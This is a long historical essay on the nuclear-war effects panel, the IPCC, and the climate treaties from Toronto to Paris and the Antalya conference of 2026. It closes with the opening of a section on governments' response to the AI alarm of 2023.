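The subject has had an official body again since 24 December 2024, when the UN General Assembly created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. According to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, 144 countries backed the resolution, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* names the panel's 21 members. They first met in September 2025, and Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review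 Conference* (2026) describes a public consultation the panel held in New York the following April. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

The panel has links to the alarm of 1983. One member, Georgiy Stenchikov, co-wrote a Soviet simulation that Sagan cited that year. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists the 1988 study, and the 1985 and 1986 resolutions that preceded it, among the panel's background documents.

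But Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) traces the immediate push for the panel to scientists who advise the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a ban that none of the nuclear powers has joined. In 2023 they recommended a new study. No organisation carried on the work between 1988 and 2024, so the panel does not continue an earlier body and cannot make the alarm's legacy durable. It inherited the question and a scientific literature from individual researchers who had continued the work, often with money from foundations and disarmament groups.

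The panel may not count as an institution in its own right. It has a legal basis and a procedure, but its mandate is to write one report. Unless the General Assembly gives it more work in 2027, it will be a commission of inquiry that disbands after reporting, as the 1988 study group did.

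## A scientific panel answerable to governments: 1988 and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reports repeatedly, unlike the UN's panel on nuclear war. It has completed six rounds of reports and is working on a seventh. As an assessment body, it reports what scientists know about climate change but has no power to order action. Officials started planning the panel in 1986, mainly because US government agencies could not agree on how to respond to the scientists who were already giving advice. People often date it instead to the summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee, during a severe drought, that global warming had begun.

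### Villach and the group of six

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, to discuss carbon dioxide and other gases that trap heat in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), through which national weather services cooperate, sponsored the meeting together with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The scientists concluded that by about 2030 these gases together might trap as much extra heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. They urged governments to take this into account in their policies, and asked the sponsors to consider a global treaty if necessary.

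Little of the science in the Villach findings was new. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared them with earlier assessments and found the same range of warming in an American report of 1979. The advice had changed much more. In 1980, participants at an earlier meeting in Villach had said it was premature to plan how to manage carbon dioxide.

Franz gives several reasons why the scientists went further in 1985. They came as individuals, and the organisers asked them to set aside their countries' policies. When they counted methane and other gases along with carbon dioxide, they expected serious warming within their own or their children's lifetimes, rather than late in the next century. Governments had also just adopted a convention on protecting the ozone layer, which made another environmental treaty seem possible. Thomas Malone, an American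 scientist who had urged "caution not panic" before Congress in 1984, told the meeting that he had changed his mind and now favoured a treaty. The other gases seem to have mattered mostly as a reason for urgency. The debate later returned to carbon dioxide and fossil fuels, and Franz found no coalitions of cattle ranchers or rice farmers, whose work produces methane, joining it.

In July 1986 the sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each chose two of its six members. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said that the group had "no money and no muscle". Another, Gordon Goodman, got a foundation grant for two workshops in late 1987, whose participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) doubts that science could support a single threshold for the whole world, and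 regards the choice of a tolerable rate as a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make.

The group's isolation was a worse problem than its lack of money. It did not have to report to its sponsors' governing bodies, let alone to national governments, and one observer compared its members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations. Pearce and Mahony (2023) also describe the group as arguably too distant from policymaking to be effective. It last met in 1990.

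### The decision to create a panel

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted to repeat his success with the ozone convention. After Villach he wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz urging the United States to act, and in 1986 a board of officials from several US agencies debated how to reply. Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* reports that most of the agencies opposed negotiating a treaty. Senior officials thought the evidence was incomplete and contradictory, and the remedies were likely to be expensive. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was not the work of government officials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department supported a treaty, but suggested that governments first assess the science themselves. The board compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" for that assessment.

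The United States took this idea to the WMO, where the country had great influence as the UN system's largest funder. Agrawala's history gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Villach meeting |
| July 1986 | Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases set up |
| 1986 | US agencies agree to propose an intergovernmental assessment |
| May–June 1987 | The WMO's congress, and then its executive council, call for one |
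| 25 March 1988 | The WMO asks governments whether they want to join an "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" |
| May 1988 | The panel gets its first secretary |
| 23 June 1988 | Hansen testifies |
| November 1988 | The panel meets for the first time |

Michael Oppenheimer, an American scientist who helped to organise the 1987 workshops, wrote in 1989 that they had shaped a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, and that the conference had given impetus to the panel. This does not explain how the panel originated, because the WMO's council had already called for an intergovernmental assessment a few months before the workshops and a year before the Toronto conference.

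### What Hansen and the drought added

Hansen told the senators he was 99% certain that the unusual warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance, and attributed it to the build-up of greenhouse gases. The Upper Midwest was suffering its worst drought in fifty years, and he said that warming would make heatwaves more likely. The Toronto conference, which opened a few days later and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions, drew so many journalists that the organisers had to add press rooms. By September George Bush, then running for president, was promising to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". The following year, *Time*, *Newsweek* and even *Sports Illustrated* ran major stories on warming.

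Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who welcomed the attention, complained that most of the coverage contained very little science. The long-term warming trend was real, but the public became alarmed partly because of a single hot summer, which is very weak evidence of such a trend.

The hot, dry summer of 1988 may have broadened the panel's task. The WMO's 1987 resolution covered only the size, timing and impact of climate change. That summer, the WMO and UNEP expanded the panel's draft terms of reference to include possible responses. In the autumn, Malta asked the UN General Assembly to have the panel also review policies and possible elements of a treaty. But the panel might have ended up with the same task anyway. Its first secretary, N. Sundararaman, already favoured a comprehensive assessment because he had worked on one in the United States in the early 1970s.

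In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was more than ready when the policy window opened, because the main governments had already accepted it. Public alarm probably helped the panel by making membership important. Countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sent 14 delegations to the first session in 1988 and 48 to the session that approved the first report in 1990.

### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

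According to Hecht and Tirpak, some American agencies wanted the panel because they saw an assessment as a way to "buy time" before they had to make serious policy choices. The White House shared this reluctance. Fossil-fuel companies opposed action, and the United States was the largest emitter of greenhouse gases.

Others wanted to control who spoke for science. The Department of Energy had been preparing its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for some of the same experts, which may partly explain why it insisted on government involvement. American officials were also wary of Tolba, who had dominated the ozone negotiations and antagonised several US allies in Latin America. They therefore proposed that UNEP share the panel with the WMO. Allan (2014), reviewing research on climate governance, describes the panel as an attempt to "reassert governmental control"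 over the scientific process.

The EPA and the State Department had nearly the opposite aim. An international assessment had helped governments agree to protect the ozone layer, and both hoped another would do the same for climate. The agencies could support one proposal because they expected different things from it. They had disagreed in public for years. In 1983 the EPA warned of potentially catastrophic warming, and at about the same time the National Research Council advised waiting for more research.

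*International Cooperation* (2026), part of a history of climate science published by the American Institute of Physics, is more critical of the design. It argues that requiring every government to agree on the wording of reports was meant to be a "recipe for paralysis", and describes American fossil-fuel lobbyists advising oil-producing states at an early meeting on the rules. This is a plausible account of what the lobbyists wanted, but not of what the EPA or the State Department wanted. Hecht's testimony also calls for some caution. Agrawala traces an early design for the panel to a group that included Hecht, so he had reason to remember it as more than a delaying tactic.

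There was also a good argument for involving governments, whatever the motives in Washington. Agrawala thinks the scientific case for a climate treaty in 1985 was at least as strong as the case for the ozone convention. But a climate treaty would affect energy, and therefore whole economies, and no coalition of influential governments was ready to support one. Most of the Villach scientists came from rich countries and represented only themselves. Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, said that many developing countries "simply do not trust assessments" in which their own people had not taken part.

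### How the panel writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, which send delegates to its plenary sessions. The WMO and UNEP are its parent organisations and provide its secretariat. An elected bureau of scientists leads the work, and working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. In 1988 governments gave the chairs of these groups to Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States respectively, as they had agreed beforehand.

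The panel does no research of its own. Its authors assess published work in several steps:

1. Outline. Governments agree on what the report will cover and elect its scientific leaders, as InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, an independent review of the panel's procedures, explains.
2. Authors. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the leaders of each working group choose among them. The authors are volunteers.
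3. Expert review. Specialists comment on a first draft. For the impacts report of 1995, each chapter had between 20 and 60 expert reviewers.
4. Government review. The authors revise the draft and send it to governments and to the experts again.
5. Approval. Delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, and must reach consensus on every sentence. They accept the longer chapters as a whole, without editing each line.

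The panel developed much of this procedure after it was founded. For the first report, in 1990, its bureau set no review requirement for the working group on responses, which was made up mostly of lawyers and negotiators. Industry lobbyists and treaty negotiators then began to examine the panel's work more closely, and in 1993 it adopted formal rules, including line-by-line approval.

Lobbyists also learned to use the rules. During the second assessment, American industry groups submitted identical comments as individual experts, through non-governmental organisations and through the US government's review. Reviewers who agree with a draft tend not to comment, so a few persistent critics can look like a majority.

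### The price of a life

A dispute in 1995 shows how far governments' power over the text extends. One chapter of that year's report on the economics of climate change, written by a team under the British economist David Pearce, estimated the damage from warming in money. It valued a death in an OECD country at $1.5 million and a death in a developing country at $150,000, largely because people in richer countries could afford to pay more to reduce their risk of dying.

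The chapter's figures did not change during review. Reviewers could object, but the authors decided how to respond, and the working group's staff could only try to persuade them. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC on another part of the same assessment, suggests that these authors may have ignored critical comments.

The working group's report then went to government delegates, who refused to approve it in July 1995. No IPCC report had failed at this stage before. Delegates approved it that October with a summary that said there was no consensus on how to value lives or add those values up across countries. The authors kept their calculations in the chapter, and governments could not remove them, so readers who looked up the chapter found a more confident treatment than the summary suggested. The panel later appointed review editors to check that authors responded properly to comments.

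### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has approved a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it as the work of foreign activists. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the first negotiations on a climate treaty, thought the process had also taught many officials about the problem and made them willing to negotiate, which he considered key to the signing of the treaty in 1992. Ripert had chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not neutral, but Hecht and Tirpak also say that the panel's first scientific report triggered the treaty talks. The agencies that had hoped for a delay got one of about four years. A later government can still reject what an earlier one approved, as the US withdrawals from climate agreements have shown.

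The approval sessions are slow and sometimes chaotic. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late at four in the morning, with most delegates on the podium shouting at one another. Small island states wanted stronger warnings about rising seas, while oil producers wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. AIP calls the result "lowest-common-denominator science", but reports that the scientists had enough prestige in 1990 to stop delegates from making it meaningless.

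Governments have been more successful at removing material that embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut about three-quarters of the text on international cooperation from a draft Summary for Policymakers. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped write the draft, later joked to a reporter for the Rainforest Journalism Fund that it should be called the "Summary by Policymakers". The deleted material remained in the full chapter, which far fewer people read.

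The panel's reports have underestimated some aspects of climate change but not others. In 2012 the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues found that global temperature had followed the panel's projections closely, but that the sea had risen about 60% faster than its best estimate. The 2007 report's sea-level range excluded possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because models could not yet calculate them. A chapter of the same assessment notoriously overstated the danger to Himalayan glaciers, saying that they might disappear by 2035.

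Only part of the caution came from governments. Models limited the sea-level estimate before any delegate saw the summary. The historians Keynyn Brysse and Naomi Oreskes and their colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to choose the less dramatic conclusion because their profession values restraint. A panel of independent scientists might therefore have been nearly as careful about physical forecasts, though probably blunter about policy.

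Agrawala proposed replacing consensus on the summaries with approval by a large majority, so that one or two governments could not hold up everyone else. That would have made the process faster but also given the outvoted governments an excuse to reject the result.

### Money, reports and the dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC has been very durable, and it has done its main job repeatedly, publishing its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23. It has done so with very little money and few employees. In the mid-1990s, fewer than eight professional staff ran the secretariat and all three working groups. Governments fund the panel through voluntary contributions, and in those years it spent almost half of its budget bringing experts from developing countries to meetings. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* puts the budget approved for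 2027 at $11.7 million.

The panel nearly began 2027 without an approved budget because governments could not agree on when the next reports should appear. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second one is due to finish at a UN climate conference in late 2028. Some governments want all three working groups to report in time for it. Others want to spread the reports over 2028 and 2029, arguing that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025 and should not rush science to fit a political calendar. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out the four options that remained after a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026:

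| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase is due to end in June 2028, and under all of these options only the physical science report would be ready by then. The argument is about whether the other two reports will be available to the ministers and diplomats who negotiate the final outcome. This matters because those reports cover the damage countries face and what they could do about it.

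The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in nearly three years that failed to settle the dates. By then the dispute had spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without an approved budget, the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments met online in early December and agreed on a partial budget, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to.

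The panel announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Governments postponed talks on the timetable until their next meeting, in Singapore in March 2027.

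## A treaty to be tightened later: the climate convention and binding emission cuts

IPCC reports do not require anyone to cut emissions, so any limit had to come from governments. The best-known early proposal came from the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988), where more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met in Toronto that June. In their closing statement, they called for cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to about 20% below their 1988 level by 2005. Four years later, governments signed a climate convention that did not commit any of them to a particular cut. Many expected to add binding limits later, as they had just done for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

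The participants in Toronto regarded a 20% cut as a start, since they thought stabilising carbon dioxide levels in the air would take cuts of more than 50%. Industrialised countries would go first. About half of the initial reduction would come from saving energy and the rest from changing how the world produced it. The 20% target seems to be based on what countries could manage by 2005, since the conference statement doesn't derive it from any safe level of warming. Nobody at the conference had the authority to commit a government to the target.

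The statement also recommended a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures but leaves specific obligations to later agreements called protocols. Canada took this up at once. In *Letter dated 21 September 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*, Fortier (1988) told the UN that his government would invite legal experts to Ottawa the following February to discuss an "umbrella" convention on the atmosphere.

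### How the targets disappeared

The first attempt to turn the Toronto idea into a government commitment failed in November 1989, at a meeting of ministers in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. Most countries there were willing to stabilise their emissions by 2000. According to Hecht and Tirpak, the United States, supported by Japan and the Soviet Union, blocked a declaration with specific goals. A White House statement (1989) described the result as an agreement to stabilise emissions "as soon as possible".

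Formal negotiations began near Washington in February 1991. The European Community wanted a treaty with targets and dates. The United States wanted a framework, and offered to publish a national plan for limiting its emissions instead of accepting a target. Three of President Bush's advisers did most to shape the American position: his chief of staff, John Sununu, his budget director, Richard Darman, and his chief economist, Michael Boskin. Hecht and Tirpak, who both worked at the EPA, describe three concerns:

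1. Cost. Boskin's office estimated that switching to cleaner energy could cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100. Other official studies were much less alarming. One by Congress's technology office found that the country could cut its emissions by about 30% within 25 years at little cost.
2. Payments abroad. Sununu and Darman had already opposed a fund to help poorer countries replace ozone-destroying chemicals, because they feared it would set a precedent for climate.
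3. Science. The advisers did not think the evidence of warming justified the expense.

Robert Reinstein, the chief American negotiator, thought climate change was more a matter of energy policy than of environmental policy. ADST's *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015), drawn from an interview with him, reports his view that countries would not budge unless money and economic development were at stake. That may be the best short explanation of why the talks were so difficult, since environment ministers could promise to cut emissions, but energy and finance ministers made the decisions that mattered.

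By April 1992 government analysts projected that existing programmes would bring American emissions in 2000 to within 1.5–6% of their 1990 level. The White House still refused a binding target, because faster economic growth or cheaper oil could push emissions well above the projection. Emissions did exceed the projection, growing by more than a tenth during the 1990s.

European governments had mixed motives too. Hecht and Tirpak suspect that many of them supported targets partly to show leadership by challenging Washington. Germany could promise a cut of 25–30% by 2005 largely because it expected to close inefficient factories in the former East Germany. The Community was relying on a carbon tax to meet much of its own goal, but the tax never won approval. These are the views of two American officials, but the failure of the tax gives them some support.

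Most developing countries did not want targets for themselves. They argued that industrialised countries had caused the problem and should deal with it first, and India proposed that any commitments by poorer countries should depend on financial help. The final text adopted that principle.

Bush would not promise to attend the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 until he had a climate treaty he could accept. This gave him considerable leverage, because a summit without the American president would have looked like a failure. In April Britain's environment minister, Michael Howard, went to Washington, where British officials drafted a paragraph vague enough for both sides to agree to. Bush telephoned other leaders to recommend it. Governments adopted the convention on 9 May, and 154 of them signed it in Rio.

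### What the convention requires

The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it does not specify that level. Its most important duty falls on developed countries, which must adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on the results "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", as quoted in *The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky 2016). A United Nations draft of 30 April had called this a "guideline". The final wording is slightly stronger, but a country can miss the aim without breaking the treaty.

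Suppose a rich country emitted 500 million tonnes in 1990 and 560 million in 2000. It would still have met its obligations if it had passed some energy-saving laws, published its figures and let other members review them. It would have broken the treaty if it had stopped publishing, even if its emissions had fallen to 450 million. Developing countries also had to report, less often and with financial help, but had no emissions level to aim for.

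Because the aim could be met jointly, developed countries nominally achieved it. Their combined emissions in 2000 were slightly below their 1990 level because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed. Emissions from the other developed countries had risen.

The convention took effect in March 1994. It required its members to review at their first conference whether the duty on developed countries was adequate, which gave supporters of stricter limits an early chance to reopen the question.

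### Why this had worked for ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that these gases could destroy the layer of ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in 1985 that called for "appropriate" measures and more research but set no limits. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

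The climate negotiators hoped to repeat this sequence, but carbon dioxide was a much harder problem.

| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies; one, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Every country, and nearly everybody who drives, heats a home or uses electricity |
| Substitutes | Within reach by the late 1980s, often from the same companies | In 1992, mostly nuclear and hydroelectric power; wind and solar were expensive |
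| Cost | The EPA put the American cost at about $21 billion, against benefits of more than $3 trillion | Disputed, with American estimates ranging from very little to trillions of dollars |
| Trade measures | Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty | None in the convention or its protocols |
| Who gained | Rich countries, which expected fewer skin cancers, and firms that could sell the substitutes | Mainly future generations and poor countries; coal and oil producers stood to lose |

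The estimate of costs and benefits implied that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country joined, so it had little reason to hold out for concessions. The trade rules gave less willing governments a reason to join, because a country outside the treaty could lose both its suppliers and its customers.

Tightening also became easier over time. Once DuPont and its competitors had invested in substitutes, they wanted stricter limits on the old chemicals. In 1990, when the White House opposed the fund for poorer countries and the talks nearly collapsed, the heads of major companies joined the EPA in appealing to Bush, who changed his mind. Oil companies probably would not have made a similar appeal in 1992.

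The procedures also differed. A two-thirds majority of the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they make major decisions by consensus, and a few determined governments can block a decision.

This comparison may make the ozone problem look easier than it seemed at the time. In the mid-1980s chemical companies still warned that substitutes would be expensive and slow to arrive. The treaty created demand for substitutes, which was one reason they came sooner and cost less than expected. If governments had agreed to binding emission limits in 1992, clean energy might also have become cheaper sooner. But the world needed far more new power stations than new refrigerants, and no company could have supplied them within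 a decade.

The ozone treaty has also limited warming, because the CFCs it phased out trap heat. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that it had already done far more to limit warming than the first climate protocol would do even if every country met its target.

### Kyoto

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the convention's members decided that the existing duty was inadequate and agreed to negotiate binding targets for developed countries, with no new commitments for developing ones. C2ES's *History of UN Climate Talks* notes that the US Senate rejected this arrangement. In July 1997, five months before the talks were due to end in Kyoto, senators voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any agreement that limited American emissions without limiting those of developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American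 economy.

The resolution did not bind the president, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so negotiators in Kyoto had reason to doubt that the United States would ratify the result. The American delegation went ahead anyway and secured rules that let countries meet part of their targets by paying for reductions elsewhere. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

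The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008–12, with a separate target for each country.

| Country | Target compared with 1990 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | −8% | Met |
| United States | −7% | Never ratified |
| Japan | −6% | Met with the help of purchased credits and forests |
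| Canada | −6% | Announced its withdrawal in 2011, well above its target |
| Russia | No change | Met easily, because its economy had collapsed in the 1990s |
| Australia | +8% | Met, after ratifying in 2007 |

Every country that had a target under the Kyoto Protocol and did not withdraw complied, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues, although nine needed credits to do so. The protocol illustrates the difference between compliance and effectiveness. Russia and Ukraine met their targets without needing any climate policy and had unused allowances to sell. Neither the United States nor China was obliged to cut emissions, and China's nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

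Exempting developing countries was fair in 1997, when rich countries had emitted most of the carbon dioxide that people had added to the air. But the exemption also left most of the later growth in emissions outside the protocol's limits. The Senate objected out of self-interest, but the weakness it pointed to was real. When the United States then refused to ratify the protocol, China and India had a good reason to keep rejecting limits of their own.

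The second round of targets, for 2013–20, was weaker still. Japan and Russia took none. Ratification was so slow that the new targets became legally binding only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

### From Copenhagen to self-chosen pledges

In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen hoping to agree on a successor to Kyoto. *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky 2010) explains that they had to decide whether to extend Kyoto or write an agreement that also covered the United States and the developing countries. A group of leaders produced a short accord on the last night. Several countries that had not helped draft it objected, and the conference only "took note" of it.

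Copenhagen looked like a disaster at the time, but its accord introduced the approach that later succeeded. Rich countries and developing ones, including China and India, wrote down what they were prepared to do. In 2011 members agreed to negotiate an agreement that would apply to all of them. Three years later the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced their plans together.

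The Paris Agreement of December 2015 requires each country to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and to replace it every five years with one that is expected to be more ambitious. Countries must also report on their progress. They choose what to pledge and have no legal duty to achieve it, because many governments strongly opposed such a duty. The agreement's obligations mostly concern procedure, but Bodansky (2016) argues that it is still a treaty and that complying with them is not voluntary.

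The American Senate influenced this design without voting on it. According to Carbon Brief, President Obama's lawyers held that an agreement with no binding targets did not need the Senate's approval. On the final day in Paris, the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. The Americans objected to "shall", and the final version says "should".

Paris solved Kyoto's coverage problem by leaving countries mostly free to choose what they promised. Bodansky thinks this modest approach gave governments a firmer foundation to build on. However, a government can pledge what it already intended to do. The conference that adopted the agreement acknowledged that the first pledges were not enough to meet the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C, and preferably to 1.5 °C. The five-year cycle was meant to close the gap by making countries compare their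 efforts and feel embarrassed by weak ones. INPO put similar pressure on American utilities, but it had the backing of a regulator that could close their plants.

### Whether the treaties changed anything

The Toronto goal is a simple test. These figures are rounded from estimates by the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

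| | Billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Emissions in 1988 | 22 |
| Emissions in 1990, the convention's base year | 23 |
| Toronto goal for 2005 (22 × 0.8) | 17.6 |
| Emissions in 2005 | about 30 |
| Emissions in 2025 | about 38 |

The world therefore missed the goal by about 12 billion tonnes in 2005. Twenty years later it was emitting more than twice the Toronto conference's target, and about two-thirds more than in 1990. If the convention was meant to reduce global emissions, it has failed so far.

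Forecasts of future warming are more encouraging. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming this century was 3–3.5 °C, and UNEP reported in 2025 that it had since fallen. UNEP's latest projection is 2.8 °C under current policies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Emissions growth slowed from roughly 3% a year in the 2000s to less than 1% a year in the decade after Paris. Half a degree less warming would spare many people from floods, heatwaves and failed harvests.

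The pledges have improved much less than the policies. Bodansky cites a December 2015 estimate that full delivery of the first pledges would limit warming to 2.4–2.7 °C. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes the UN's October 2026 report, which put the figure at 2.6 °C, up 0.3 °C from a year earlier. The report attributed part of the increase to the United States abandoning its pledge. The 2015 and 2026 estimates come from different groups using different methods, so they can be compared only roughly. But the small gap between 2.6 °C for pledges and 2.8 °C for policies suggests that governments now promise little more than they are already doing.

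It is hard to say how much of the improvement the treaties caused. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, largely because German subsidies had created a market and Chinese factories had expanded to supply it. American emissions fell mainly because cheap gas replaced coal. Neither development required a UN agreement. But the European Union set up its carbon market to help meet its Kyoto target, and many countries wrote their first national climate plan because Paris required one. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who studies the negotiations, told Carbon Brief that the treaties had in a way "already done their job", since the shift to cleaner energy was well under way.

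That claim is too generous, because emissions are still near their highest level. The treaties probably did help slow the growth of emissions, mostly by giving governments, companies and investors a shared expectation that fossil fuels would become less welcome. Falling prices then made it cheaper to act on that expectation. Nobody can measure the two effects separately, but the binding limits that the negotiators of 1992 intended to add later contributed little to the slowdown.

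### The 2026 conference in Antalya

At their 31st meeting, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the convention's members failed to agree on the main political text. The Turkish and Australian hosts had proposed an "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours because it made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries were more concerned about money, including a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. The conference reached no decision on that target. The meeting ended on 22 November, two days late, after the longest session in the history of the talks.

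Accounts differ on who was to blame. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) accuse the EU of threatening to walk out and say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses. They write for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from the perspective of developing countries. The EU could fairly answer that a climate agreement with no mention of fossil fuels would have been worth little. Because decisions required consensus, neither side could adopt its preferred text over the other's objections.

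Members agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Most were procedural or limited. One moves an adaptation fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement alone, which removes one of Kyoto's few remaining functions. Talks made no progress on guidance for future pledges or on reforming how the convention makes decisions, and both topics passed automatically to the next conference, in Ethiopia in November 2027.

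Some governments are trying to make progress without consensus. About 80 signed a pledge in Antalya to meet 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. A growing group also supports national plans for moving away from fossil fuels. These coalitions can set stricter goals because reluctant countries don't have to join, but those countries include some of the largest emitters.

### The American withdrawals

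On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the climate convention and the IPCC but not the ozone treaties.

| Body | American standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Climate convention | Still a member; withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027 |
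| Kyoto Protocol | Signed but never ratified |
| Paris Agreement | Outside since 27 January 2026 |
| IPCC | No formal exit procedure exists; the government has stopped taking part and paying |

The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records the American notice of 27 February 2026 to withdraw from the convention. No country had previously announced that it would leave. The United States had left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined under President Biden three months later.

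In practice, the government had stopped taking part before it gave notice. Carbon Brief reports that in 2025 the government failed to submit the emissions data that the convention requires and sent no delegation to that year's conference. It also stopped paying its share, normally about 22%, of the secretariat's core budget. The businessman Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the shortfall.

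The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025. US officials also missed a plenary session for the first time that year, and Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) reports that they missed another in Bangkok in March 2026. Fifty-five authors from US institutions are still working on the next assessment, and universities are raising money for their travel, but the US government will have no say when other governments approve the wording.

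A withdrawal from the convention could last longer than a withdrawal from Paris alone, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. To rejoin Paris in 2021, Biden only had to send a letter and wait 30 days. After February 2027, a president who wants to return to Paris will have to rejoin the convention first, which takes 90 days. Some American lawyers think the Senate's unanimous approval in 1992 would still be valid. No court has tested that view, and Depledge believes the Senate would have to vote again, which would again require a two-thirds majority.

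## The alarm over AI in 2023 and what stood at the end of 2026

Governments reacted faster to the alarm over AI in 2023 than to the alarm over climate change that followed the hot summer of 1988. They took four years to sign a climate convention. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, they had held a summit, announced two testing institutes and commissioned a scientific report. Most of what they set up for AI still existed in December 2026, but very little of it could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

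### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within two months. Researchers had written about the dangers of advanced AI for years, but few people outside the field had used a system that could hold a conversation or write a working program. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, was clearly better, which suggested that further improvements would come soon.

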